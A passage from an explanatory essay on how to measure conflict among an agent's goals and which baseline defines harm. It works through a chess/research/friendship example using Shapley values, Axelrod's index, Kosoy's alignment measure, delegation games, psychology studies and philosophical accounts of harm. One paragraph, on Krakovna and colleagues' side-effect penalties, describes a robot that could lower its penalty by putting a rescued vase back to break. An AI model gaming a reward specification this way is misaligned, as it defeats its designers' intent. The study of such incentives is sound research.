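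The ratio of what a goal takes from the others to what it contributes can exceed 1 on a badly planned day. Five hours of chess take 2.828 from the other goals and contribute 2.236, a ratio of 1.26. The difference is the net loss of 0.592 we found earlier, so a ratio above 1 means the chess made that day worse overall. Calculating the ratio, however, requires the weight of chess. If that weight were 2 instead of 1, the ratio would be 0.63 and the same five hours would be a net gain.

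### The average over all orders

The Clarke payment treats the tested goal as if it were added last, after the day has already been allotted to research and friendship. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation that gives no player a special place in the order. Each player's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. The shares always sum to the total proceeds.

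To apply this to goals, we need the best total for every combination of them. With nine hours and square-root satisfaction, the best total is three times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For all three goals that is 3 × √(4 + 4 + 1) = 9. Chess then adds the following amounts:

| Goals already present | Best total before chess | Best total with chess | Added by chess | Share of the six orders |
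|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2/6 |
| Research | 6 | 6.708 | 0.708 | 1/6 |
| Friendship | 6 | 6.708 | 0.708 | 1/6 |
| Research and friendship | 8.485 | 9 | 0.515 | 2/6 |

The average is 1.408, the Shapley value of chess. Research and friendship get 3.796 each, and the three values add up to 9.

No goal can have a negative value in this example. When a new goal arrives, the agent can keep the day it had already planned, and the new goal adds zero or more to that day's total. This argument fails if satisfaction can be negative. If the agent is dissatisfied with less than four hours of chess, so that chess contributes √c − 2, every number in the "added by chess" column falls by 2 and the Shapley value becomes −0.592. This matches the loss on the five-hour day only by coincidence. The sign now depends on where we set zero on the chess scale, so we would have to justify that choice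 before using the result as evidence against chess.

Averaging can also hide a real loss. Suppose that merely having the chess goal distracts the agent for two hours a day, leaving it seven usable hours. Its best total is then 7.937, compared with 8.485 for an agent without the goal, so it is worse off by 0.548. The Shapley value of chess is still positive, at 0.671, because a third of the orders put chess first, and an agent with no other goals gains a good deal from acquiring one. The actual agent has two other goals, so it does not get that gain.

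### Axelrod's index

The political scientist Robert Axelrod published a measure of conflict of interest in 1967 and developed it in a book of that name three years later. He was thinking of two parties who bargain, each of whom can veto any agreement. If they fail to agree, they get a fixed outcome that he calls the no-agreement point. Plot one party's payoff along each axis and draw the rectangle that runs from the no-agreement point to the point where both parties get the best they could hope for. Then:

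conflict = infeasible area of the rectangle ÷ whole area of the rectangle

If both could have their best at once, the whole rectangle would be feasible and conflict would be zero.

Suppose an agent divides a day between research and friendship, and the no-agreement point is an idle day, which satisfies neither goal. With constant returns, each hour spent on a goal adds the same satisfaction, so the frontier is a straight line between opposite corners of the rectangle and conflict is 0.5. With square-root returns, the frontier is the quarter circle x² + y² = 1, where x and y are the two satisfactions as fractions of their maxima, and conflict is 1 − π/4, or about 0.215. Conflict is lower in this case because returns diminish, so half the day is enough to satisfy each goal fairly well.

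Changing the weights stretches the rectangle and the feasible area in the same proportion, so research and chess also have a conflict of 0.215, as does any other pair of goals with square-root returns. We therefore don't need to find a common scale, but the index can't distinguish a trivial goal from a vital one.

The measured conflict depends on the choice of zero point. Suppose that by habit, unless it decides otherwise, an agent spends a quarter of its day on research and a quarter on friendship, and wastes the other half. If we start the rectangle from that day, measured conflict rises from 0.215 to 0.412, although the goals and the number of hours are the same. When two parties can veto each other, their situation determines the no-agreement point. A single agent can't fail to agree with itself in quite the same way, so we would have to stipulate how far each goal is achieved by default.

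Axelrod expected more conflict of interest to make conflictful behaviour more likely, other things being equal. Malouf and Roth tested the index in a bargaining experiment in *Disagreement in Bargaining* (1981). It predicted well how long people took to reach agreement in a given game, but not how often they failed to agree.

That mixed result fits a complaint in Hausken's (2007) *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria*. He considers situations like two firms that both want a common standard but each prefer their own. Say that one standard gives them payoffs of 4 and 3, the other gives them 3 and 4, and holding out for different standards gives them 1 and 2. The rectangle has an area of 3 × 2 = 6, of which 1 is infeasible, so the index is 1/6. If we add options that give the first firm 6 or the second firm 5, in each case leaving the other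 with no more than it gets when they hold out, the index rises to 2/3. Hausken objects that neither firm could hope to get the other to accept such an outcome, so these options should not affect the index.

Hausken's deeper disagreement with Axelrod is about how much a side loses by holding out. If the first firm's payoff from disagreement rises from 1 to 2, Axelrod's index rises from 1/6 to 1/4. Axelrod reasons that people with less to lose from a dispute have less reason to give in. Hausken thinks the index should fall, because when one side loses nothing by holding out, the other side can see that it will hold out, and gives in. By conflict, Hausken means how often disputes actually occur, whereas Axelrod means a condition under which people bargain.

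Hausken's first objection is weaker when applied to goals. Someone who wishes he could have both a full life of research and a full life of friendship is measuring his situation against an impossible point, and his distance from it is part of what troubles him. The second objection has no clear counterpart, because goals do not hold out against each other. The finding about time may apply better, since a person with strongly conflicting goals might take longer to decide how to spend an evening, but Malouf and Roth's experiment was about bargaining between people.

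### How well one player serves another

Correlation is an obvious candidate for measuring how closely two players, or two goals, are aligned. In a game, the correlation between the players' payoffs is −1 if one player's gain is always the other's loss, and +1 if they always get the same payoff.

One objection is that correlation gives equal weight to all outcomes, including those that no sensible player would choose. For example, the four days from the earlier discussion of normalisation have 0, 1, 4 and 9 hours of chess, with the rest divided equally between research and friendship. Over these days, the correlation between chess and the combined satisfaction of the other two goals is −0.90. If we add a day on which the agent does nothing, it becomes −0.30, and with three such days it is +0.04. Correlation is also symmetric, so it can't show whether chess interferes with research or research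 interferes with chess.

In 2021 the researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure without this symmetry. To find out how well player B serves player A, hold A's strategy fixed and compare what A receives with the worst and the best that B could have given:

alignment of B with A = (A's payoff − worst B could give A) ÷ (best B could give A − worst B could give A)

The result is 1 if B treated A as well as possible and 0 if B treated A as badly as possible. The formula does not include B's own payoffs, so B can score 1 by acting selflessly, even in a game of pure opposition.

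For chess, B chooses the hours of play, and A represents the other two goals and divides the remaining time between them as well as possible. This departs slightly from Kosoy's formula because A adjusts to B's choice. A gets 0 in the worst case, when B takes all nine hours, and 8.485 in the best, when B takes none. One hour of chess scores 8/8.485 = 0.943, four hours score 0.745 and five hours score 0.667.

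Research also takes four hours on the agent's best day, and its score is 5/6.708, or 0.745. Research therefore gets the same score at its ideal amount as chess does at four times its ideal amount. Under square-root returns, the score depends only on how many hours a goal takes from the others, however much the agent gains from those hours.

Some people in the discussion that produced the measure objected that it rates a particular act, whereas we call an agent or an incentive aligned or unaligned based on many situations. Kosoy had partly allowed for this, since one can require B's act to be B's best response, or require both strategies to form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. But the equilibrium version is undefined in some games. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, each player's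 equilibrium strategy is to randomise evenly. Nothing the other player does then changes the expected payoff, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

Someone suggested counting such cases as perfect alignment, because B can't act against A. Kosoy preferred to leave them undefined, because B could equally be called perfectly opposed to A. For goals, leaving them undefined seems wrong. If an agent likes the view from a road it would take anyway, that liking clearly doesn't set back its other goals, even if the ratio is undefined.

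Other proposals do take B's interests into account. One compares how B's acts rank by B's own payoffs with how they rank by A's, assuming that A responds afterwards. By this measure, chess is completely opposed to the other goals, because more hours are better for chess and worse for them. The same is true of research, and the result doesn't depend on whether a goal takes one minute or nine hours. Another proposal measures the rate at which a player will give up its own payoff to raise the other's. At the agent's best split, moving a little time from chess to research lowers the payoff for chess as much as it raises the payoff for research, so the rate is 1. But we can choose weights that make any split the best one. With the weights we chose for the day with four hours of chess, the rate is 1 on that day too.

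### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) offers a more complete set of measures. It studies people who each delegate to a machine that then interacts with the others' machines, such as self-driving cars choosing between two routes. The players can do badly because they want different things, which is a failure of alignment, or because they are bad at getting what they want, which is a failure of capability. The distinction fits the chess player. His goals conflict no more on a day when he plays for five hours than on a day when he plays for one, but how well he manages them differs.

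For alignment between two players, Sourbut and colleagues first normalise each player's payoffs by subtracting a central value and dividing by their size. The measure is then:

individual alignment = 1 − ½ × distance between the normalised payoffs

The paper's experiments use the mean as the central value and ordinary straight-line distance. With those choices the measure reduces to 1 − √((1 − r)/2), where r is the correlation. The measure is 0.03 for chess and the other two goals on the four days above, and it rises to 0.19 if we add the idle day. It counts outcomes that nobody would choose. The paper defends this on the grounds that which outcomes players reach depends on their capabilities, and how far their preferences agree should not.

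For a whole group, they measure how far each player's normalised payoffs are from a rescaled version of the group's total welfare, and give more influence to players with stronger preferences:

collective alignment = 1 − the weighted average of these distances

On the four days, the measure is 0.27 for the three goals, which is 0.73 short of 1. Chess accounts for exactly half of this shortfall, and research and friendship together account for the other half. Whenever a group has two sides, each contributes the same amount, because the weighted deviations from the group's welfare must cancel out. The measure therefore gives no grounds for blaming chess for the conflict.

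Sourbut and colleagues also compare the best welfare that players can reach with the ideal welfare they would have if everyone got their best outcome at once. In the nine-hour example, the goals' separate maxima are 6, 6 and 3, which average 5, while the best possible day averages 3. They prove an upper bound on this gap that shrinks as collective alignment rises. In simulations with random games, average welfare rose with each of their measures of alignment and capability.

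A small conflict does not guarantee a good outcome, however. The paper constructs a family of games in which collective alignment is arbitrarily close to 1 and every player responds perfectly to the others, but welfare at the only equilibrium is almost the lowest possible. It also shows that fully capable machines whose preferences exactly match their owners' may fail to maximise the owners' total welfare. The outcome will be on the owners' Pareto frontier, but it may be the wrong point if the relative sizes of the machines' payoffs differ from those of the owners' payoffs. Choosing among points on the frontier requires weights, which the alignment scores do not provide.

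### Equal scores and opposite verdicts

To test whether any of these scores can show that a goal is against an agent's interests, we can look for cases where the score stays the same but the answer changes. The table uses three agents that differ only in the weight of chess or the time they give it. The last two rows use the list of four days.

| | Weight 1, one hour | Weight 1, four hours | Weight 1.5, four hours |
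|---|---|---|---|
| Net value compared with no chess | +0.515 | −0.161 | +0.839 |
| Loss to the other goals | 0.485 | 2.161 | 2.161 |
| Kosoy's measure | 0.943 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| Shapley value | 1.408 | 1.408 | 2.373 |
| Axelrod's index, research and chess | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Correlation of chess with the rest | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Collective alignment | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

The loss to the other goals and Kosoy's measure are the same for both agents that play for four hours, although one loses by playing and the other gains. The Shapley value and collective alignment are the same for both agents with a weight of 1, although one plays a sensible amount and the other plays too much. Axelrod's index and the correlation are the same for every agent. Collective alignment is lower for the agent that gains by playing than for the one that loses, because a conflict is more serious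 when the goal matters more.

These scores measure the size of a conflict or, in the case of the Shapley value, a goal's average contribution. None of them alone determines whether net value is positive or negative. For the agents that play for four hours, that also depends on how much the chess is worth, which is 2 for one agent and 3 for the other. The loss is 2.161, so playing is a net loss for the first agent and a net gain for the second. But this comparison requires the weight that the agent had hoped to avoid using.

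### Asking people about their goals

Psychologists have no feasible set to calculate with, so they ask people how their goals affect one another. *Aiming at a Moving Target* (Gorges and Grund, 2017), a review of thirty years of research, reports that people typically list between 10 and 15 goals when asked what they are trying to achieve. Emmons and King (1988) had people rate, for each pair of such goals, whether success in one would help or harm the other. Riediger and Freund (2004) asked about interference and facilitation separately, since two goals can compete for time and still help each other in other ways.

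Unlike the Clarke payment, these ratings can be positive or negative. But the sign only reflects a goal's effect on the other goals, and a goal that harms all of them may still do more good than harm.

Researchers also distinguish conflict over limited resources from inherent conflict, where the goals themselves or the ways of reaching them are incompatible. The nine-hour example involves only conflict over limited resources, which a longer day would ease. Gorges and Grund illustrate inherent conflict with a manager who tries to be friends with the staff while evaluating their performance.

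They also point out that whether goals conflict can depend on how specifically the goals are described. Being a good friend need not conflict with being successful at work, but a party tonight may conflict with a deadline. Two acts that serve the same goal can also compete, as when someone has to choose between one friend's party and helping another friend move house. A questionnaire about broad aims may miss such conflicts, and people may not notice a conflict until they try to act on both goals.

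Some of the cost may not appear in a time budget either. In research on motivational interference, people performed worse and had a worse experience when they were still thinking about an alternative they had rejected, even if they never switched to it. If the chess player spends four hours on research while thinking about the game he is missing, his research will suffer more than a count of the hours would show.

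### Conflict and well-being

Emmons and King found that people with more conflict among their goals reported more negative feelings and more physical complaints. A 2017 meta-analysis of the later studies, by Gray and colleagues, also linked more conflict to lower well-being, though differences between the research designs limited what it could establish. In *Goal conflict and well-being*, Kelly, Mansell and Wood (2015) compared the evidence on several related problems and concluded that goal conflict impedes well-being, but that the evidence for this was weaker than for ambivalence, or mixed feelings about attaining a particular goal.

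Moberly and Dickson (2018), in *Goal conflict, ambivalence and psychological distress*, studied goal conflict and ambivalence in young adults. People with more conflict had more symptoms of anxiety and depression at the time, but conflict did not predict worsening symptoms over the following month. This could be because distress makes people see more conflict among their goals, because something else causes both, or because a month is too short for the harm to show. The University of Exeter's *Goal conflict linked to psychological distress* (2018) explains ambivalence as a sign of a deeper conflict that the person is unaware of. For example, someone may hesitate to start an intimate relationship because it threatens a more abstract goal of independence. Rating stated goals in pairs could miss such a conflict.

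Newer studies differ on how much goal conflict affects life satisfaction. *Does Goal Conflict Necessarily Undermine Wellbeing?* (2021) found that people with more conflict were less satisfied, whereas *Why are hedonists less happy than eudaimonists?* (2023) found no significant effect and noted that some earlier studies had found none either. One possible reason is that people react differently to conflict. *Individual differences in mixed emotions moderate the negative consequences of goal conflict* (Berrios, Totterdell and Kellett, 2017) examined whether the effects of conflict depend on how readily a person feels good and bad at once, a state that earlier research had linked to self-control and a sense of meaning.

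Giving one goal priority may not bring relief, at least at first. In the experiments of *Managing conflicting goals through prioritization?* (2021), people who favoured one of two competing goals did not feel less conflict. When the researchers stressed that both goals were important, those who prioritised felt more conflict and reported worse moods and less control. The researchers caution that feeling torn may have led people to prioritise. Even so, settling on weights of 2, 2 and 1 may not end an agent's discomfort.

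Even if goal conflict were firmly linked to distress, that link would not measure what people gain from the conflicting goals. *Linking Goal Progress and Subjective Well-Being*, a meta-analysis of 108 independent samples, found a correlation of 0.43 between successful goal pursuit and well-being. Chess may therefore conflict with a player's other goals and still be one of the better things in their life. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (2025) examined people who disengage from goals when they run into difficulty. Disengagement correlated with less progress (−0.15), but also with less stress (−0.25), anxiety (−0.21) and depression (−0.14).

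These are averages over many people and many goals. A chess player can learn from them that giving up the game might deprive him of something he values and might also make him calmer. To find out which effect is larger for him, he would have to compare his life with chess to his life without it, and the result would depend on what he did with his evenings instead.

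## The choice of baseline for gain and loss

A man who asks whether chess is against his interests is asking for a comparison, even if he doesn't say with what. Brian Barry (1964) made this point about politics in *The Public Interest*. He argued that when we say a policy would be in someone's interests, we implicitly compare it with another policy, often that of leaving things as they are. He defines a policy as being in a person's interest if it "increases his opportunities to get what he wants", which requires a baseline from which to measure the increase.

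The nine-hour example shows how much the comparison matters. Suppose the agent plays chess for four hours and divides the other five equally between research and friendship. With the original weights of 2 for research, 2 for friendship and 1 for chess, the day's total is 8.325.

| Baseline | Total for the baseline | Net value of the four-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| The best day without chess | 8.485 | −0.161 |
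| The best plan, with one hour of chess | 9 | −0.675 |
| A habit of six hours of chess | 7.348 | +0.976 |
| Nothing but chess | 3 | +5.325 |

Every row uses the same goals, weights and day. A player who has just cut down from six hours can therefore be pleased with his day while a friend who knew him before he took up chess regrets it, even if they agree on all the facts and on what matters to him.

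### Which comparisons are relevant

Barry saw that a free choice of comparison would make talk of interests worthless. Someone who could pick any alternative could present almost any proposal as a benefit to everyone, since even unemployment and stagnation look good beside nuclear war. Almost any proposal is also less in my interest than a tax of a pound a head paid to me. Everyone else can say the same of a tax paid to them, so no proposal would be best for everyone. Comparing the four-hour day with nine hours of chess resembles the comparison with nuclear war. Comparing it with the best possible plan is closer to the comparison with the tax, since hardly any real day would be as good.

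Barry's solution for public policy, at least as a first approximation, is to consider only proposals that treat everyone affected the same way. A slaveholder may do better under rules that let him assault others than under a law against all assault, but such rules do not treat everyone alike. That leaves a choice between banning assault for everyone and allowing it for everyone. People are similar enough in strength that a ban is better for everyone.

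The corresponding baseline for goals would be three hours per goal, which totals 8.660. Measured against it, the four-hour day is a loss of 0.336. But this baseline is open to the earlier doubt about whether goals should be weighted equally.

Barry also distinguishes the capacities in which a policy affects someone. A rule that journalists must disclose their sources may give a journalist a little more security as a member of the public, but he may lose more as a journalist because his sources stop talking to him. His "net interest" is then against the rule. Compared with the best day without chess, the four hours are worth +2 to our agent as a chess player, −1.08 as a researcher and −1.08 as a friend. These figures describe the conflict well, but the agent could calculate them only after choosing the day without chess as its baseline.

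*The Appeal to the Public Interest* (1973), an article that builds on Barry's account, compares each policy with "the accepted available alternative". In its example, which applies to any limited budget, three large programmes (employment, health and education, and defence) compete for the same funds. Every policy within each programme may be in the public interest compared with its own alternative, but unless there is a tie, only one programme can be in the public interest compared with the others. Each of the agent's four hours of chess is likewise a gain compared with an idle hour, since the first adds 1 to the total and even the fourth adds 0.268, but together they leave the agent worse off than a well-planned day without chess.

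### What would have happened otherwise

Philosophers who write about harm have often looked for a baseline that nobody has to choose. The counterfactual comparative account uses what would have happened without the event in question. As Hanna (2015) states the account in *Harm*, an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if the person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than he is as a result of the event. The closest world is the one most like ours in other respects.

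If the chess club had been closed tonight, the agent would have had four free hours. If it would have divided them perfectly between research and friendship, playing was a loss of 0.161. If it would have wasted two of them, the day would have totalled 7.483, so playing was a gain of 0.841. Playing is a gain if the agent would have wasted more than about 20 minutes, and few people would waste less than that. In the deactivation trials described earlier, for instance, people who left Facebook spent about three quarters of the time they saved on other apps.

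The verdict also depends on how we describe the event. In the closest world where an agent does not play chess for three hours, it presumably still plays some. It may play for two and three quarter hours, which would give a total of 8.729. The three-hour day totals 8.660, so playing for three hours was slightly harmful. But the best day without chess totals 8.485, so if the agent would otherwise have had that day, playing chess at all was beneficial. Both verdicts can be true of the same evening, because the first is about how long the agent played and the second is about whether it played. Someone who says "chess is bad for me" may have either comparison in mind.

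A more famous difficulty is preemption, where one event brings about a result that another event was about to bring about anyway. In Ben Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if the heart attack had not, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The account therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him, which most people find hard to accept. Hanna defends the account by distinguishing overall harm from pro tanto harm, which is harm in some respect, and argues that, given this distinction, preemption cases do not obviously refute the account.

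Suppose that without chess our player would have spent the same four hours on poker and enjoyed them no more. The counterfactual account then implies that chess has not harmed him. This is the answer he needs if he is deciding whether to give up chess, because quitting would not give him more time with his friends. It is misleading if he wants to know why he has lost touch with them, because he spent those evenings playing chess.

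### Missed benefits

Bradley's other objection is that the counterfactual account counts some failures to benefit people as harms. Suppose Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not changed his mind, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley says that merely failing to benefit someone is not harming them.

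Hanna defends the verdict. He argues that the Joker harmed Robin by preventing him from getting a benefit. The Joker did so only by making Batman change his mind, and that change of mind had the same effect on Robin. So if the Joker's action harmed Robin, Batman's did too, though only a little. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they are more willing to call an act harmful when they think it is wrong.

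The account also doesn't turn every unconferred benefit into a harm. Batman could have given Robin the Batmobile too, but if he had not decided against it, he might never have considered it, and Robin would still not have received it. Justin Klocksiem goes further and argues that when someone changes his mind about a gift, this suggests he was never likely to give it. Hanna thinks this depends on why he changed his mind. A man who keeps a hat out of selfishness would probably have kept it anyway, but one who keeps it because a critic mocked it might well have given it away if he had ignored the critic.

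Hanna suggests that someone who still thinks Robin suffered no harm could amend the account to require a loss of some minimum size. The critic of chess could do the same, but would then have to decide how large the loss must be. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, the loss from the four-hour day would be large enough if we compare it with the best plan, but not if we compare it with the best day without chess.

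The difference between harming and failing to benefit matters mainly because people may owe it to one another not to do harm, while they are often free to keep a benefit for themselves. When an agent wastes its own evening, it is both the one who withholds the benefit and the one who misses out. There are no competing claims to the evening, so the usual reason for treating a missed gain more leniently than a loss is much weaker. We may still want to separate the mild complaint that the agent could have done better from the grave one that it suffered a net loss, but we can do that by saying which comparison each complaint uses.

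Bradley concluded in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) that the notion of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that moral theorists should replace it with better-behaved notions. Applied to chess, his proposal would have us report only the four net values in the table. The agent could still use them to plan its day, since the totals rank every option. But there would be no single answer to whether chess is against its interests, so the agent could not be right or wrong about that.

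### Letting the conversation set the comparison

Alastair Norcross keeps the word "harm" but lets its baseline vary. On his view, an act harms a person if it leaves the person worse off than "the appropriate alternative" would have, and the context in which we speak helps determine which alternative is appropriate. The player's friends might compare his present routine with a day without chess and say that chess has harmed him. His doctor might compare it with the six hours he used to play and say that it does him no harm. Both could be right, because they are using different baselines.

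Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, defends this view with the case of an agent facing 100 buttons, numbered 0 to 99. The agent presses button 99, which causes a victim terrible pain. Lower numbers would have caused less pain, and button 0 none, but pressing nothing would have caused slightly more pain than button 99. Compared with doing nothing, then, the agent has benefited the victim. Norcross thinks that in almost any conversation about the case, people would treat button 0 as the appropriate alternative, because it would have prevented the pain at no extra effort or risk, and so would count pressing 99 as harm.

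Norcross then adds a bystander who would have pressed button 0 if the agent had not been there. The act is still a benefit compared with what would have happened if the agent had stayed inactive at the controls, but it is a harm compared with what would have happened if the agent had been absent. Ben Eggleston, whose *Some Acts Really Harm* argues against Norcross for a fixed standard, had defended both baselines, and Norcross points out that at most one can be correct.

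Eggleston objects that if Norcross were right, someone could truthfully call an act a harm one day and truthfully deny it the next. Norcross replies that many words work like this. A politician who tells two audiences "my proposal is popular" may be right when speaking to one and wrong when speaking to the other. He adds that such cases would be rare for harm, since an act like poking someone in the eye with a sharp stick leaves the victim worse off than nearly any alternative people would have in mind.

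That reassurance is less helpful for chess, where the likely alternatives lead to opposite conclusions. Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, raises the general objection that Norcross has not adequately specified the context or the appropriate alternative. He prefers to state the contrast without claiming that any one alternative is the appropriate one. We would then say only that four hours of chess are worse than none and better than six. Erik Carlson argues that the counterfactual account is incompatible with the prudential and moral relevance of harm, and that neither context nor explicit contrasts solve the problem.

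A simpler worry is that a person thinking about his own life partly chooses the context. A player who does not want to stop can always compare his situation with his worst month, and a perfectionist can always compare his with the best plan. This would not trouble Norcross much, because he gives harm no role in fundamental moral thinking and holds that once we know how all the options compare, a verdict of harm adds nothing. But then the context can explain what the player means by "bad for me" without helping him decide whether his worst month is the right comparison.

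### Comparison with the past and with doing nothing

Another natural baseline is how well off the person was before. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, rejects the counterfactual account and defends a comparison over time, on which harm is a loss of well-being. She adds a second standard that needs no comparison, the presence of ill-being, because neither standard alone classifies every harm correctly. On the comparison over time, Batman's heart attack counts as a loss whatever the cannonball would have done. This comparison is less useful for a long-standing goal. If the player has spent four hours a day on chess since childhood, he has not lost anything he used to have. Unruh's second standard applies only if his life contains something bad in itself, such as loneliness, and a life can lack anything of that kind and still be poorer than it might have been.

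Victoria Krakovna and colleagues compare three similar baselines for discouraging unnecessary side effects of AI systems in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). If designers penalise every departure from the starting state, the system has an incentive to prevent changes that would have happened anyway, such as a person eating lunch. If they instead compare the result with a world in which the system never acted, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt can lower its penalty by putting the vase back afterwards, so that it breaks as it would have without the robot. Comparing each step with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive. But if the robot has opened a door and wind coming through it is about to knock over a vase, the robot has no incentive to close the door, because the baseline already includes the open door.

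### A default level of welfare

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, combine an exact definition of causation with a default, a level of welfare below which an outcome can count as harm. Their framework describes a situation by variables, such as whether Batman has a heart attack, and by equations that specify how some variables depend on others. One variable, O, is the outcome. A utility function u gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1, and d is the default utility. Suppose that the agent does x and the outcome is o. Then x harms a person if two conditions hold:

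H1. u(o) < d, so the outcome is worse than the default.

H2. For some alternative x′ and some better outcome o′, doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

The act strictly harms the person if a third condition also holds:

H3. u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would really have happened if the agent had done x′.

H2 and H3 can involve different outcomes because the definition of causation allows us to hold some facts fixed at their actual values while we change x to x′. Batman dies if his heart stops or the cannonball kills him, and the cannonball kills him only if it hits him while his heart is still beating. If we remove the heart attack and change nothing else, the cannonball kills him, so o″ is death. But the cannonball did not actually kill him, and if we hold that fact fixed while removing the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and H2 holds. If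 the default is that he is alive, H1 holds too. H3 is also satisfied, because o″ is no worse than what actually happened.

In the golf clubs example, Batman keeps a set of clubs instead of giving them to Robin. Whether this harms Robin depends on H1, which requires that his welfare fall below the default. Nothing in the original story suggests that Robin could expect the clubs, so Beckers and colleagues set the default at his welfare without them and conclude that Batman has not harmed him. They then change the story so that Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs at the start of every season. They think a plausible default is now that Robin receives a set, in which case Batman harms him by keeping them.

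In their tipping example, a customer considers leaving a tip and decides to keep the money. In the United States, where a waiter depends on tips and nearly always gets one, they take the default to be the waiter's welfare with a tip, so the customer harms him. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the default is his welfare without one, so the customer does not harm him. The two cases can have the same causal structure and utilities and differ only in the custom.

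H3 matters in a case where a self-driving car detects a stationary vehicle ahead on a highway. The car will hit the vehicle within 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to react to an alert. The car steers into the safety fence, and Bob suffers a minor injury (utility 0.5). Hitting the vehicle would have injured him much more severely (utility 0), and escaping unhurt would have had utility 1. The default utility is also 1.

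H1 holds because 0.5 is below 1. To check H2, we hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary vehicle, and suppose that it had not steered into the fence either. Bob would then have been unhurt, so steering into the fence caused his injury and harmed him. But if the car had really done nothing, it would have hit the vehicle, so H3 fails and the harm is not strict. The manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob claims that if the car had alerted him, he would have steered around the vehicle in time. If we add alerting him to the car's options and believe his claim, he would have escaped unhurt, so H3 holds and the car strictly harmed him. The definition does not resolve the dispute, but it shows that the dispute is about which options were available.

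Beckers and colleagues keep H2 because the default may be out of reach. Without H2, any act that causes an outcome below the default would count as harmful. If a disease allows only temporary relief, a successful operation still leaves the patient below a default of good health, but it has not harmed her. H2 gives this result because no alternative would have been better.

We can apply the definition to the nine-hour example by dividing every total by 9, so that the best possible day has a utility of 1 and an idle day has 0. The four-hour day then has a utility of 0.925. The agent chooses its day directly, with nothing waiting to preempt it, so H2 and H3 both hold whenever some other feasible day would have been better. That is true of every day except the best one. The best day can therefore never harm the agent, which agrees with the all-goals inequality. For every other day, the default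 alone decides:

| Default | Utility of the default | Does the four-hour day fall below it? |
|---|---|---|
| The best plan | 1 | Yes |
| The best day without chess | 0.943 | Yes |
| A habit of six hours of chess | 0.816 | No |
| Nothing but chess | 0.333 | No |

Whether chess harms the agent also depends on which options we list. Suppose the agent can choose only between three hours of chess and the best day without any. The three-hour day is better, so H2 fails, and chess does not harm the agent whatever the default is. If we add a one-hour day, H2 holds, and the three-hour day is harmful when the default is the best plan. Beckers and colleagues find the same sensitivity in the case of a woman who breaks another woman's arm while saving her from drowning. Whether the rescue was harmful depends partly on whether we count a rescue without the broken arm as an option.

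### A default action and the amount of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead. They first work out what would have happened to the person under the default, and then separate the cases where the actual act left the person worse off from those where it left the person better off:

harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

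benefit = expected value of max(0, actual utility − utility under the default)

The difference between the two is the expected net gain over the default. Keeping them apart shows something that the net gain conceals. Imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With no treatment as the default, the results are:

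| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Benefit: survivors who would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Harm: deaths among those who would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |
| Net gain over no treatment | 30% | 30% |

An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between the treatments, but doctors prefer Treatment 1. Richens and colleagues represent this preference by subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures how averse the agent is to causing harm. If λ is above zero, the agent prefers Treatment 1.

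It is less clear that an agent should be averse to harm in this sense when it plans its own days. Suppose one way of playing chess leaves it 0.3 better off every day, while another leaves it 1 better off on half its days and 0.4 worse off on the other half. Both average 0.3 a day. With the treatments, the patients who die are not the ones who gain from the higher cure rate, but here the same agent has both the good days and the bad ones. It therefore has less reason to give extra weight to the losses, though it may still prefer a steady life.

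Beckers and colleagues object to default actions with the case of an allergic patient. A doctor prescribes a drug, and the patient has a very rare reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor has clearly harmed the patient, if only by accident. But prescribing the drug was standard practice, so if standard practice is the default, the doctor took the default action and the harm is zero by definition. A default utility avoids this result because the patient's health falls below the default whatever other doctors would have done.

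A possible reply comes from Richens and colleagues, who recommend different defaults for different questions. They would compare a medicine with a placebo to measure the harm it causes, and with standard clinical practice to assess negligence. On this approach, the drug harmed the patient but the doctor was not negligent, which seems right. But we have to know which question is being asked before we can choose a default, and someone who asks only whether the doctor harmed the patient has not made that clear.

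The objection is stronger when the goal has become a habit. If a man's default is what he does on an ordinary evening, then the longer a bad habit lasts, the more firmly it becomes his default. If he ordinarily plays chess for four hours, four hours of chess can never count as harming him.

*Quantifying Harm*, a companion paper by Beckers and colleagues, measures the amount of harm as the shortfall from either the default or the better alternative, whichever is lower. Using the lower of the two prevents an unattainable default from inflating the harm. For the four-hour day, measured in totals, the harm is 0.161 if the default is the best day without chess and 0.675 if the default is the best plan. *Quantifying Harm* also argues that adding up each person's expected harm is not always the right way to judge an act that may affect many people.

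### Whether a chosen default is circular

Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default. They expect reasonable people to disagree about it, and they consider this flexibility an advantage of their definition. For example, if people disagree about whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain has harmed the patient, the definition treats this as a disagreement about the default.

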